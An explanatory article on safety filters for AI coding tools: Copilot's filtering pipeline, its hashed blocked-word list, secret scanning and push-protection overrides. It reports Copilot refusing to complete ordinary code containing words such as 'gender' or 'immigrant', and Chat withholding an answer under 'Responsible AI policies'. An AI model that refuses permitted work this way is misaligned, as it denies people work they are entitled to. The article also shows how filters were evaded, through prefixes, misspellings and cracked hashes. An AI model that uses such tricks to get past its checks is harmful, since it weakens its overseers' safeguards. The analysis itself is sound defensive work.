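# Safety filters for AI-generated code: blocked words, leaked secrets, personal data and destructive commands

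## How code assistants check their output, and how such checks are scored

In a code assistant, a language model suggests code and a programmer accepts or rejects it. In a coding agent, the model also edits files and runs commands by itself. Both are now common. On GitHub, where most open-source programmers keep their code, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

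A code assistant can write text that is offensive or that reveals personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Its output can also contain a secret, which is a string that grants access to something, such as a password, an access token or an API key (which one program uses to identify itself to another). It can also write a command that deletes files or a database. Companies therefore use output filters, which check what a model has written before a user sees it or a computer runs it. The simplest filters examine only the characters of the text, which causes many of their problems, because whether text is harmful usually depends on what it refers to or does. For example, a string of forty random characters may be a working key to a company's payment account, an expired key, or an example from a manual.

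Bad output is more dangerous when the assistant executes it. A person who reads a bad suggestion can delete it, but a command has already taken effect by the time anyone looks, with all the permissions of the account that ran it. For example, the Unix command `rm -rf build` deletes the folder `build` and everything in it without asking for confirmation. In most projects this is harmless because the next compilation creates the folder again, but it destroys the work of anyone who keeps their only copy there.

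In FAQ answers from 2024, GitHub advised users of its assistant Copilot to make sure that their editor does not run generated code before a person has reviewed it. GitHub added that the product is named Copilot, not "Autopilot". By July 2026, Copilot had a command-line agent with an autopilot mode. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot agents, users typically grant this mode full permissions.

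### One suggestion through GitHub Copilot

Copilot is a good example because GitHub has described its checks in order. The fullest account is *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, an undated guide by Ryan Salva, a vice-president of product at GitHub. It traces a request to the model and back, and comes from the time when OpenAI made all of Copilot's models.

When a programmer types a comment asking for a function that sends an email, Copilot builds a prompt, the text that the model will receive, from the open file, related files, file paths and the address of the repository (the project's store of code and its history). The prompt first goes to a proxy, an intermediate server that GitHub controls, and reaches the model only if it passes GitHub's tests there. GitHub tests it for toxic language (hate speech, sexual content, violence, evidence of self-harm), for relevance to programming, and for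 attempts to trick the model into revealing how it works.

The response comes back through the same proxy, where it faces the tests for toxic language and relevance again and then three more:

- The code-quality check looks for obvious bugs and common security holes such as SQL injection, in which a stranger's input ends up running as a database command.
- The check for unique identifiers looks for email addresses, GitHub URLs, IP addresses (the numbers that locate computers on a network) and hard-coded credentials, which are secrets written directly into the code.
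- The public-code check, which administrators can leave off, compares the suggestion with the public code on GitHub. It ignores spaces and tabs, and it blocks matching suggestions longer than about 150 characters.

In its FAQ, GitHub gives the last threshold as 65 lexemes (the names, numbers and symbols that make up a program) and also counts near-matches. Salva says about 1% of suggestions match public code, mostly in new projects or files, where the model has little context.

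If a response fails any of the five tests, the programmer receives a shortened version or nothing. In the email example, the model might well fill in a sender's address, and the identifier check would then cut the suggestion. Salva does not explain whether or how the check distinguishes real addresses from made-up placeholders. A programmer who receives half a function has little way of finding out what the filter removed, so hardly anyone outside GitHub can count the filter's mistakes.

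It is hard to establish how much of this still holds in 2026. In July 2026, GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions, the completions that appear as one types, still listed filters for harmful or offensive content and for insecure code. It also listed the public-code check, which can now label a match with its source instead of blocking it. The card lists no check for unique identifiers. Credentials may still be covered by the insecure-code filter, because GitHub's 2024 FAQ counted them among the insecure patterns that its filters block or point out, but no other listed filter covers email and IP addresses. In the same FAQ, GitHub declined to guarantee that Copilot would never output personal data, though it said that such suggestions in its own tests were typically synthetic and not tied to real people. *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow*, a training unit from GitHub's parent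 company, Microsoft, describes a personal-data filter on the prompt but no check for identifiers in the response. It is therefore prudent not to rely on Copilot to remove email addresses from its suggestions.

GitHub promises less for its other Copilot products. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat, as it stood in August 2026, content filtering exists only "at times" and operates "when enabled". GitHub also warns that an agent may produce code that matches public code even where an administrator has set the public-code setting to "Block". However, the Copilot agent that runs on GitHub's servers scans its new code for secrets and vulnerabilities and tries to fix what it finds. Salva's account of the older pipeline does not mention this step.

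### Where else a filter can sit

A proxy between the model and the user is one of several places to filter secrets and personal data. The earliest is the training data, where a model's developer can remove them from the code so that the model has less of this material to repeat. The model can still copy a password from its prompt if the programmer has the file containing it open.

Editor controls address that problem by letting an organisation list files that Copilot must not use as context. In a comment under his Microsoft developer blog post, *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls*, jorgebalderas (2025) conceded to a reader that these exclusions did not apply in the command-line tool or in agent mode, and recommended keeping sensitive data out of the working folder altogether. Another reader replied that this is rarely possible because old projects often need secrets on the developer's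 machine just to build and run. GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced in September that the exclusions now apply in the Copilot app and command-line tool for business and enterprise customers.

The next position is the commit, when a programmer or agent records a change in the project's history. GitHub (2026) made its secret scanner generally available to coding agents in May, so that they can check their changes before committing them. The scanner returns the type of secret, the file and line, and advice on removal, according to GitHub's documentation. Defra, the British environment department, tells its developers to scan all AI output for secrets before committing it and to keep the automatic scan in their shared build system switched on. GitHub's push protection works at the next step, the push, which uploads commits to a shared server,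 and it refuses an upload that contains a secret it recognises.

Agents also allow a check just before a command runs. Copilot's command-line agent asks the user for permission before it modifies files or runs commands that may be dangerous, unless the user has chosen not to be asked. Developers who build their own agents on Copilot's software can add a check before each tool use. A command guard, a program that inspects each command and can block it, would run at this point.

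A filter that acts later can use more information. While the model is writing a line of code, nobody may know where that line will end up, but at the upload the destination is known, including whether strangers can read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check on the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that takes into account whether the destination of an upload is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could throw away unsaved work, the check also receives the current state of the repository. The drawback of acting late is that there is no further filter to catch a miss.

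### Regular expressions and model tokens

Wherever it sits, a filter needs a way to recognise its target. The usual tool is a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings. Here is a simple one for IP addresses:

`[0-9]{1,3}(\.[0-9]{1,3}){3}`

`[0-9]{1,3}` stands for one to three digits, and `\.` for a full stop. The round brackets group a full stop with the digits after it, and the final `{3}` requires that group three times in a row. The expression matches 8.8.8.8, the address of a public server that Google runs. It also matches 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself and which reveals nothing, 999.999.999.999, which cannot be an address, and 2.14.0.3, which may well be a program's version number. A longer expression can rule out the impossible address, but no expression can tell a version number from an address by the digits alone, because some strings are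 valid as both. A program would have to look at the surrounding words.

Regular expressions are fast and predictable, and people can write their own. GitHub's customers use them to add patterns to push protection (InfoQ, 2023). A list of blocked words is cruder than a regular expression. For secrets without a fixed format, some scanners measure how random a string looks, for instance by its Shannon entropy, the average unpredictability of its characters.

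Language models process text in model tokens rather than character by character. A model token can be as long as a common word or as short as one character. Model tokens are unrelated to access tokens, which are secrets.

### Scoring a filter

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless text that it flags or blocks, and a false negative is harmful text that it lets through. Precision is the share of flagged items that are what the filter looks for, and recall is the share of all such items that the filter flags. A filter that flags everything has perfect recall, so neither measure is very informative without the other.

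Because secrets are rare in code, a detector with low error rates can still have low precision, meaning that few of the strings it flags are secrets. If 100 of 1,000,000 strings are secrets, a detector that finds 99% of the secrets and wrongly flags 1% of the other strings will flag 99 secrets and 9,999 other strings, for a precision of about 1%.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
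| Secrets | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless strings | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,098 alerts, 99 are true. The precision is 99 ÷ 10,098, or about 1%, for a detector that sounds excellent and is in fact right about 99% of all the strings. (A detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of them, which is why overall accuracy is a useless score here.)

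In general, if *p* is the share of strings that are secrets, *r* the recall, and *f* the share of harmless strings that the detector wrongly flags, then

precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the share of alerts that are true depends far more on *f* than on recall. Perfect recall would add only one true alert to the table, while halving *f* would remove about 5,000 false ones. For even half of the alerts to be true, *f* would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

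The formula also shows why precision measured on one test set may not hold on another. On a test set of 100 secrets and 100 harmless strings, the same detector would raise 99 true alerts and one false one, a precision of 99%. People use "false positive rate" both for the share of harmless strings that a tool flags and for the share of alerts that are false. In the earlier example, the first is 1% and the second is 99%.

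### Why false alerts matter

Someone has to review and dismiss each of those 9,999 false alerts. According to GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, developers then spend more time sorting alerts and less time fixing real leaks, repairs slow down, and people lose confidence in the tool. GitHub had already restricted push protection to highly identifiable secrets and worked with the services that issue them to keep false positives low, so that developers would trust the alerts (GitHub, 2023). This restriction lowers recall, because a password that a person made up has no identifiable format.

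Permission prompts are the extreme case. An agent that asks before every command is in effect a filter that flags almost everything, so its precision is bound to be very low. People then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic later found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. On its own, that is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the commands are probably safe and should be approved. But Anthropic also had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replace the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

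Two things weaken this evidence somewhat. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with its automated check. But the stakes were as low at the first prompt as at the fiftieth, so low stakes alone do not explain the decline. People also seem to read questions that are worth reading. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

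Many users go further and turn off the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, even though the command-line option that disables all the prompts is named `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

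## GitHub Copilot's list of blocked words

In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, discovered that GitHub Copilot came with a hidden list of 1,170 blocked words. *Banned*, an article from the university's Tandon School of Engineering, reports that Copilot did not respond to input containing a listed word and did not show output containing one. Dolan-Gavitt called this "not a very sophisticated approach—really just a list of bad words".

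The filter checks the prompt, which includes existing code, so a listed word anywhere in the prompt can block a suggestion that has nothing to do with that word.

### Recovering the words from their hashes

GitHub had stored each word as a hash, a fixed-size number that a hash function computes from text. The same text always gives the same hash, so a program can check a word by hashing it and looking for the result in the list. The program doesn't need to store the blocked words in readable form. GitHub probably hid the words because a readable list of slurs would be awkward to ship to customers. Hashing also makes the filter slightly harder to evade.

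The hash function was simple. It appears under the name `obfuscateWord` in a program by Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*. The function starts with *t* = 352,960,512 and updates *t* for each letter of the word:

*t* ← (33*t* mod 2³²) XOR *c*

Here *c* is the letter's numerical code, "mod 2³²" keeps only the last 32 binary digits, and XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The code for "x" is 120, so for the test word "xxx", *t* goes from 352,960,512 to 3,057,762,424, then to 2,121,912,064, and ends at 1,303,621,496, which is the hash.

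Nobody can read "xxx" off that number, but anyone can guess words, hash them and compare. Dolan-Gavitt's program is an add-on that lets John the Ripper, a well-known password cracker, do this with Copilot's hashes. The guesses are quite reliable when they come from a dictionary. There are about 4.3 billion possible hashes, so if the function spreads words evenly, an unlisted word has about one chance in 3.7 million of matching one of the 1,170 entries. (For the same reason, accidental matches can explain very few of the filter's false positives.)

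Guessing fails when the blocked word is not in the dictionary, so Dolan-Gavitt, under the username moyix, published a program that tries every string of eleven letters on a graphics card. There are about 3.7 quadrillion such strings, or about 850,000 for each possible hash, so a person has to pick the plausible word from a long list of mostly gibberish. A commenter soon reported a faster method that takes about a minute on an ordinary processor.

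### Political words and a function from Quake III

Besides slurs, the list contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought that some entries seemed meant more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users from offensive text, and suggested that companies do not want to be the subject of the next viral thread about AI going wrong. That seems right. None of these five words is offensive, but a model trained on public text could easily write something offensive after them, and blocking the words lets a company avoid that risk.

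The oddest entry was the name of a function from the 1999 video game Quake III Arena. The function is called `Q_rsqrt` in the game's code and appears as "qrsqrt" among the test values in Dolan-Gavitt's program. It quickly estimates one divided by the square root of a number, and is famous among programmers for its obscure trick and a comment containing a swear word. In the summer of 2021, soon after Copilot's launch, a widely shared recording showed Copilot reproducing the function, comments included, and then adding the wrong licence. GitHub probably blocked the name to stop people from repeating the demonstration.

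A word list can easily catch the name `Q_rsqrt`, but blocking it is a very weak remedy for copying. It covers only one of the functions that the model may have memorised, and the model can still write the same code under another name. It also blocks a programmer who writes an original function called `Q_rsqrt`.

GitHub introduced a more general remedy about a year later. According to GitHub's *Preview* of its code-referencing tools, users have been able since June 2022 to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code. This filter compares the code itself, so the function's name no longer matters much. But a match does not prove improper copying either. When GitHub (2021) studied how often Copilot repeats its training data, it found that some of the repeated passages were lists of prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, which any two programmers would write the same way.

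### Completion that stops at "gender"

The best-known complaint about Copilot's word filtering concerns ordinary data fields. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's forum, a user reported that Copilot stopped completing code that contained words such as "gender" or "sex". The user filed this as a bug because the behaviour was unexpected and undocumented, and guessed that GitHub was afraid of what a model trained on biased data might write. Another user, who works in the fashion industry, replied that age and gender are basic categories there and have nothing to do with politics. Someone else suggested prefixing the word with `x_` to get past the filter.

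More reports followed in early 2025 on Lemmy, a discussion site similar to Reddit, in a thread titled *Copilot purposely stops working on code that contains hardcoded banned words*. According to the opening post, Copilot also stops working when a programmer marks transaction data with the prefix `trans_`. A user who works in school technology found that Copilot would fill in "HomePhone" but not "Gender". A hospital employee quoted in the thread was on a team trying to make old and new systems store sex and gender identity consistently. A patient's recorded sex can affect treatment, since the normal range for some laboratory results depends on it.

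One Lemmy user reports that Copilot suggests nothing after `ass` but completes `asse` to `assert`, a common command in software tests. This would fit a filter that compares whole words with a list. The `trans_` report would also fit if the filter treats the underscore as the end of a word, so that it blocks `trans_date` but allows `transaction`.

These are anecdotes from people who were annoyed enough to post, and Copilot can fail to suggest something for many reasons. The most careful test is in *GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?*, an undated blog post by a data analyst who works in the programming language R. The analyst made a small table of figures for five Canadian cities and then wrote one function after another to look up a single column:

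| Column | Did Copilot complete the function? |
|---|---|
| Population | Yes |
| Median age | Yes |
| Median income | Yes |
| Percentage of immigrants | No, it stalled at three places |
| Percentage with a university education | Yes |
| Percentage of transgender people | No, it stalled at the same three places |
| Percentage of data scientists | Yes |

The three places were the ones where the next word had to be "immigrant" or "transgender": the description, the function's name and the column to select. The last row tests another explanation, that the model has seen too little code about immigration or gender identity. Code that counts data scientists by city must be even rarer, since the Canadian census asks about immigration but not about data science, yet Copilot wrote that function without trouble. One person ran this test in one language, but it makes a filter the most likely cause.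 That filter did not necessarily use the 2021 list.

The test also suggests that the filter checked Copilot's output rather than the prompt. The table at the top of the file already contained the words "immigrant" and "transgender" when Copilot completed the other functions. Assuming that the table was part of the prompt, Copilot should have stalled on every function if either word there was enough to block a response. The "HomePhone" report also suggests a check on the output. But another Lemmy user, who was writing a program to detect slurs, got no help from Copilot until the list of slurs was out of the file, which suggests a check on the prompt. Copilot may have applied a stricter rule to its output than to the prompt, or the rules may have changed between the reports.

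GitHub does not appear to have answered the forum discussion or explained the 2021 list in public. In its FAQ from 2024, GitHub says more generally that Copilot has filters to block offensive language in prompts and "to avoid synthesizing suggestions in sensitive contexts". If gender counts as a sensitive context, the missing suggestions that users reported as a bug were intentional. The same answer gives an email address for reporting offensive output but does not mention harmless output that the filter blocks, so GitHub was likely to hear more about offensive output that the filter missed than about harmless output that it blocked.

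### Inline completion and chat in 2025 and 2026

Some Lemmy users could not reproduce the problem. One asked Copilot to write a script that sorts a contact list by gender, then to show transgender people in bold, and it did both. Another user said the results differed because these requests went to Copilot Chat, where people type questions and read answers, while the complaints were about inline completion. That user then tried to get inline completion to write a similar script and failed.

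Visual Studio Magazine's *Visual Studio Dev Vexed by Copilot's Obtuse 'Responsible AI' Refusal* (2024) describes a programmer who asked Copilot Chat about the difference between `TestInitialize` and `ClassInitialize`, two labels for code that prepares a software test. Copilot withheld the answer "to meet Responsible AI policies" and gave no further reason. The complaint had the most votes of any open issue on Microsoft's feedback site for its Visual Studio editor. Microsoft later merged it with a complaint about the public-code check, so the block may have had nothing to do with offensive language, but the programmer had no way to know that.

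It is uncertain whether inline completion still has the block. The latest clearly dated reports of it are from early 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft published the editor's code for inline suggestions. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) describes seven steps between a keystroke and a suggestion, and none of them is a word filter. This is weak evidence that the block is gone, because according to Salva the test for toxic language runs on GitHub's proxy server, outside the editor.

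GitHub's 2026 documentation does not mention a word list either. GitHub says it tests inline suggestions for harms such as hate and violence, which are defined by meaning rather than by specific words. It also warns that Copilot may repeat offensive terms from a pull request when it helps write the description. A strict word list would block any slur on it, so GitHub probably does not apply one to that feature. The filter for code could still include a list.

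### Why a word is a poor guide to intent

Programs that detect slurs or clean up website comments have to contain slurs, and so do the tests that check whether those programs work. A filter that looks up single words treats the slurs in this code the same way it treats an insult.

It can also miss harm that uses no suspicious words. Compare these two lines, from an imaginary program that handles job applications:

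`gender = form["gender"]`

`if row["col7"] == "F": score -= 10`

A list that includes "gender" blocks a line of code that only reads that field from a form, even though an employer may need the field to check that its hiring is fair. The same list allows a line that marks down applicants based on column 7 of the data, because the word "gender" doesn't appear in it. If column 7 holds the applicant's sex, that line could mark down every woman.

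People can also get past a list by changing the spelling. In early 2026 Microsoft blocked "Microslop", a mocking name for the company, on its Copilot server on the chat platform Discord. Users switched to "Microsl0p", with a zero, which at first got through (PC Gamer, *Microsoft banned the word Microslop in its Copilot Discord server*). Microsoft described the block as a short-term measure against a spam campaign while it prepared other protections (Abhijith, 2026, *Microsoft gets tired of Microslop, bans the word on its Discord*). Storing the words as hashes makes this weakness harder to fix. A filter can look for near-matches to readable words, but a small change in spelling gives a different hash, so the filter has to undo the change before it looks the word up.

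The usual alternative to a word list is a classifier, a model trained on passages that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. It scores the whole passage, for instance for hate speech, and the company blocks anything above a score it chooses. A good classifier can learn that "gender" between "name" and "date of birth" is a form field, and it can detect an insult that contains no listed word. But the second line of the example doesn't show what column 7 contains, and a classifier would need the rest of the program to determine that. A classifier's mistakes are also harder to explain, because there is no entry to point to and delete.

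### The case for a crude list

Inline completion leaves very little time for checking. *How GitHub Copilot Serves 400 Million Completion Requests a Day* (Cheney, 2024), presented at a conference in November 2024, gives an average response time of under 200 milliseconds. Four hundred million requests a day is about 4,600 a second, and a filter that checks both the prompt and the response has to run twice for each. Looking up a few hundred words in a table of 1,170 hashes takes a tiny fraction of a millisecond. A classifier can also be fast, but it needs far more computation, which was a stronger objection in 2021 than it is now.

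A list also gives the same result for the same word every time, so a company can test the filter completely and correct a mistake by removing one entry. GitHub gave up part of this advantage by hiding the list. Users whose suggestions stopped at "gender" had to find the cause by experiment and could not show GitHub which entry to remove.

When the filter wrongly blocks a suggestion, the programmer loses a few seconds typing the word by hand. When it lets through a racist comment, a screenshot may be in the news the next day. So even a filter with low precision can be worth having, at least for the company. But wrongly blocked suggestions affect some users more than others. Someone who writes games may never notice the filter, while school and hospital employees run into it all day because the blocked words are the correct ones for their work.

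Blocking is much easier to justify for some words than for others. A slur with no other meaning rarely has a legitimate use in code outside moderation tools, so most blocks on it will be correct. "Gender" appears in code mostly as a field name, so nearly every block on it will be a false positive. Nobody seems to have measured how often Copilot's list is right about either kind of word, but a short list of unambiguous slurs would still be fast to check and would avoid most of the errors that users reported.

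## Matching the known formats of keys: GitHub secret scanning and push protection

Unlike a word such as "gender", which has many innocent uses in code, a string that starts with `AKIA` followed by sixteen capital letters and digits has very few, because that is the format of an access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS generates these keys by program in a format it chose, so anyone who knows the format can search for leaked keys. Many other services issue keys in their own formats, and GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* listed 532 patterns for such keys in late November 2026.

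### Access keys for AWS

The regular expression for the AWS format is `AKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}`, which matches AKIA followed by sixteen digits or capital letters. A random string of twenty digits and capitals matches if its first four characters are AKIA. Each of those characters has a 1 in 36 chance of being the right letter, so about one string in 36⁴, or 1.7 million, matches.

Most random text in real code is even less likely to match. Programmers often store images and other data as Base64, a way of writing binary data with 64 characters, including lower-case letters. At any position in such text, the chance of `AKIA` is 1 in 64⁴, and the chance that the next sixteen characters are all capital letters or digits is (36/64)¹⁶, or about 1 in 10,000. A scanner would therefore find about one accidental match in every 170 billion characters of Base64.

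Nearly all the false positives are therefore strings that somebody wrote to look like a key. AWS's documentation uses the placeholder `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`, which matches the expression and which programmers copy into tutorials and tests. A scanner can keep a list of known placeholders, but the list won't include a fake key that a programmer makes up for a test.

The expression also finds only half of what an intruder needs. The string that starts with `AKIA` is an identifier, like a username. The secret, which works like a password, is a separate string of 40 characters with no prefix and is hard to recognise by itself. GitHub raises an alert only if it finds both in the same file, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope*. This removes many false positives, since neither half is useful alone. But a programmer who puts them in separate files gets no warning, even though anyone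 who can read the repository can read both.

### GitHub's own tokens

Until 2021, GitHub's access tokens were 40-character hexadecimal strings. Git identifies each commit by a hash in the same format, so no regular expression could match the tokens without also matching commit hashes.

GitHub explained its new token format in an engineering post. The tokens still had 40 characters, but these were divided into three parts. A personal access token, for example, consists of the prefix `ghp_`, 30 random letters and digits, and a six-character checksum.

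A GitHub token's prefix, such as `ghp_`, identifies GitHub as the issuer and gives the type of token. GitHub chose the underscore because standard Base64 doesn't use it, so data encoded that way can't contain `ghp_` by accident, though data in the URL-safe variant can. GitHub expected the prefix alone to bring its scanner's false positive rate down to 0.5%, by which it probably meant the share of alerts that are false.

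The checksum is a number that GitHub calculates from the token with a standard method called CRC32. CRC32 treats the text as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carrying, and keeps the 32-bit remainder, which GitHub writes as six letters and digits at the end of the token. When a scanner finds a possible token, it repeats the calculation and compares the result with the last six characters. A fake token typed at random will almost certainly fail this check, because only one of the 62⁶ (about 57 billion) possible endings is right. The scanner can run the check without asking GitHub whether the token exists.

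The new tokens are harder to guess than the old ones, even though the checksum takes up some of their characters. The old tokens had 40 characters with 16 possible values each, which gives 40 × log₂ 16 = 160 bits of entropy. The new tokens have 30 random characters with 62 possible values each, which gives 30 × log₂ 62, or about 178 bits.

A correct checksum shows that a string is well formed, but not that it grants access. CRC32 is public and uses no secret, so anyone can calculate the correct checksum for a fake token. A revoked token also keeps its correct checksum.

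Other issuers can copy the design, as npm, the main library of JavaScript packages, which GitHub owns, did a few months later (GitHub, *Announcing npm's new access token format*, 2021). But an issuer can also change its format and break the patterns scanners use to find its tokens. In April 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that the tokens it issues to GitHub Apps, programs that work on repositories, would grow from 40 characters to about 520. The prefix is still `ghs_`, but it is now followed by the app's number, another underscore and a block of signed data. GitHub warned developers about expressions such as `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}`, which require 36 letters and digits in a row after the prefix. The second underscore in the new tokens comes too early for that, so a scanner with the old expression would miss every new token without producing an error.

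### From a refused push to an override

GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* announced in February 2024 that push protection would be on by default for public repositories. For private ones, an organisation has to buy GitHub's Secret Protection product and switch it on.

By default, GitHub blocks only highly identifiable secrets and sends an alert after the upload for the others it finds. For some services, it blocks only the most recent version of the key, because older versions look too much like other text. It does not block private keys, which prove a computer's or person's identity, or database connection strings, which contain an address and often a password, unless the customer chooses to (GitHub's *Secret scanning updates* (2025)). To help customers decide, GitHub shows them how often their own developers have dismissed each pattern's alerts as false or overridden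 its blocks (GitHub's *Configuring which secret scanning patterns are included in push protection* (2025)). Passwords lack a fixed format, so GitHub looks for them with a language model, most recently the one in GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026).

If a developer or coding agent tries to push three commits to GitHub and the first contains a live key for Stripe, a payment service, GitHub refuses the whole push. The terminal message gives the type of secret and lists up to five secrets at a time. The developer can then remove the key or open a link in the message to ask for the push to go through anyway (GitHub's *Push protection from the command line*). To remove the key, the developer has to rewrite the first commit. If they only deleted the key in a fourth commit, the first would still contain it and would be uploaded with the rest.

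Overriding the block is easier. By default, anyone who may write to the repository can do it by choosing one of three reasons. GitHub's *About push protection* lists what happens next:

| Reason the developer gives | Alert that GitHub creates |
|---|---|
| It's used in tests | Closed, marked "used in tests" |
| It's a false positive | Closed, marked "false positive" |
| I'll fix it later | Open |

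GitHub also logs the override and emails the administrators who follow the repository. An organisation can require a reviewer to approve each override. These safeguards come with the protection that an organisation sets up for its repositories. If a public repository has only the default protection, which is tied to the developer's account, an override creates no alert.

Since September 2026, customers can add a second barrier at the merge stage. GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026) describes a rule that blocks a pull request while any alert for a secret in it is open. Going by GitHub's two descriptions, the rule will stop a developer who admits that the key is real and promises to fix it later, but not one who wrongly calls it a test key, because that alert is already closed. Organisations that rely on the rule would benefit from reviewing the overrides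 too.

Some pushes also get past the check without anyone deciding to allow them. GitHub skips pushes larger than 50 MB to a public repository. Its scan of a very large push may time out, in which case it scans the code afterwards and sends alerts. GitHub also lets a secret through if the repository already has an alert for it.

### What issuers do with a reported key

Deleting a key from a public repository doesn't stop anyone who has already copied it from using it, so the issuer has to revoke it (make it stop working). GitHub therefore has agreements with many issuers to send them any of their keys that it finds in public repositories.

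GitHub does not require issuers to revoke a leaked key, and their responses vary. Volcengine, a Chinese cloud service, only emails the user and leaves the key unchanged, as GitHub (2024) noted when the company joined. AWS restricts the account that the key belongs to. Datadog's *Known compromised IAM user access key* explains that the restriction blocks actions that thieves often take, such as starting new servers, but that an intruder can still do a lot of damage with the account's other permissions. Issuers have a reason to be careful, because a customer's shop or hospital system may be using the leaked key, and revoking it without warning would take the system down.

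Leaked keys stay dangerous for a long time. Truffle Security, which develops the secret scanner TruffleHog, retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys in August 2026 and found that 88% still worked. The median age of the working keys was five years (*768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*).

### How many leaks push protection stops

GitHub has published little that would let outsiders calculate push protection's recall. In April 2025 it reported that more than 39 million secrets had leaked on its platform in 2024 and that push protection blocks "several" every minute. Thirty-nine million a year is about 74 a minute, so if both figures cover roughly the same kinds of secrets, push protection stops only a small share. GitHub emphasized precision, citing a score of 75% from a university comparison of scanners.

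The best outside evidence is Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026). The company searched a copy of 224 million public repositories, collected up to August 2025 for training AI models, and in July 2026 tried each possible secret on the service that had issued it. It found that 543,699 still worked, nearly 200,000 of them in files last changed after push protection became the default.

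Truffle Security estimates that the block roughly halves the rate at which the types it covers reach public code. But 51.8% of the working secrets were of types that GitHub does not block by default. The three largest groups illustrate the difference:

| Type of secret | Still working | Blocked by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud service accounts | 69,041 | Yes |
| MongoDB connection strings | 51,067 | No |
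| Google API keys | 33,343 | No |

Truffle Security sells a competing scanner, so it benefits from showing what GitHub misses. Its method is still stronger than most, because a secret that gives a tester access cannot be a false positive. The count leaves out leaks that an owner or issuer had repaired before July 2026, so it covers only those that lasted. Blocking may have prevented many others that would have been repaired quickly.

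The two groups that GitHub lets through have different problems. MongoDB is a widely used database program, and its connection strings are easy to recognise. GitHub rates the precision of its pattern for them as high but does not block them by default, and it gives no specific reason. One possibility is that tutorials and test setups contain many connection strings for practice databases on the programmer's own computer, and blocking those would be a nuisance.

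Google's API keys also have a clear format, but keys with very different risks share it. A Google Maps key has to appear in a web page's code, where any visitor can read it. Anyone who has a key for Gemini, Google's AI model, can run up a bill with it. Both keys begin with `AIzaSy`, and a regular expression can't distinguish them.

A key can become more dangerous without changing. In February 2026 Truffle Security disclosed that Google keys that their owners had properly published, for maps and similar services, could gain access to Gemini without the owners noticing. A scanner that correctly ignored a Maps key in 2023 would therefore have been wrong to ignore it a few years later. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* reports that Google introduced a new kind of key and planned for Gemini to reject all the old ones by September.

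### Keys from new services

A scanner that matches known key formats can't recognise keys from a service that isn't on its list yet. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became famous worldwide in January 2025, and developers began using its models in their programs. Its keys have a prefix, according to GitGuardian's *DeepSeek API Key*, so they are not hard to match. But GitHub didn't add a pattern for them until August or September 2025, along with patterns for the AI companies Mistral and Cohere (GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support* (2025)). Even then, GitHub seems to have sent alerts for these keys without blocking them.

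GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 113,000 DeepSeek keys leaked in 2025. GitGuardian sells secret detection, so large numbers are good for its business. According to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*, GitGuardian counted about 28.65 million secrets in all public GitHub commits that year, so the DeepSeek keys made up about 0.4% of the total. A single missing pattern therefore weakens a scanner only slightly overall, but it leaves that service's customers with no protection just when many of them are using it for the first time.

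Moving from alerts to blocking takes longer still. GitHub began blocking Mistral's keys by default in August 2026, about a year after it began detecting them (GitHub's *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026)). Some delay is reasonable, because GitHub can use the alerts to learn how often a new pattern is wrong before it starts blocking pushes. It also adds patterns quickly now, and DevOps.com counted 37 new ones in a single month in *GitHub Adds 37 New Secret Detectors in March*. An organisation that needs a pattern sooner can write its own.

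### Validity checks

In a validity check, the scanner tries a key on the service that issued it to find out directly whether the key still works.

GitHub described how it checks whether a secret still works in an account of cleaning up its own repositories, where its scanner had found more than 20,000 secrets. For a GitHub token, the check sends one harmless request asking which user the token belongs to. A response code of 200 means the token works, and 401 means it is invalid or revoked. A 403 means the server refused the request and a 429 means it received too many, so GitHub's staff treated those cases as undecided. They also consulted the company's lawyers, since even a harmless request uses a credential that may belong to somebody else.

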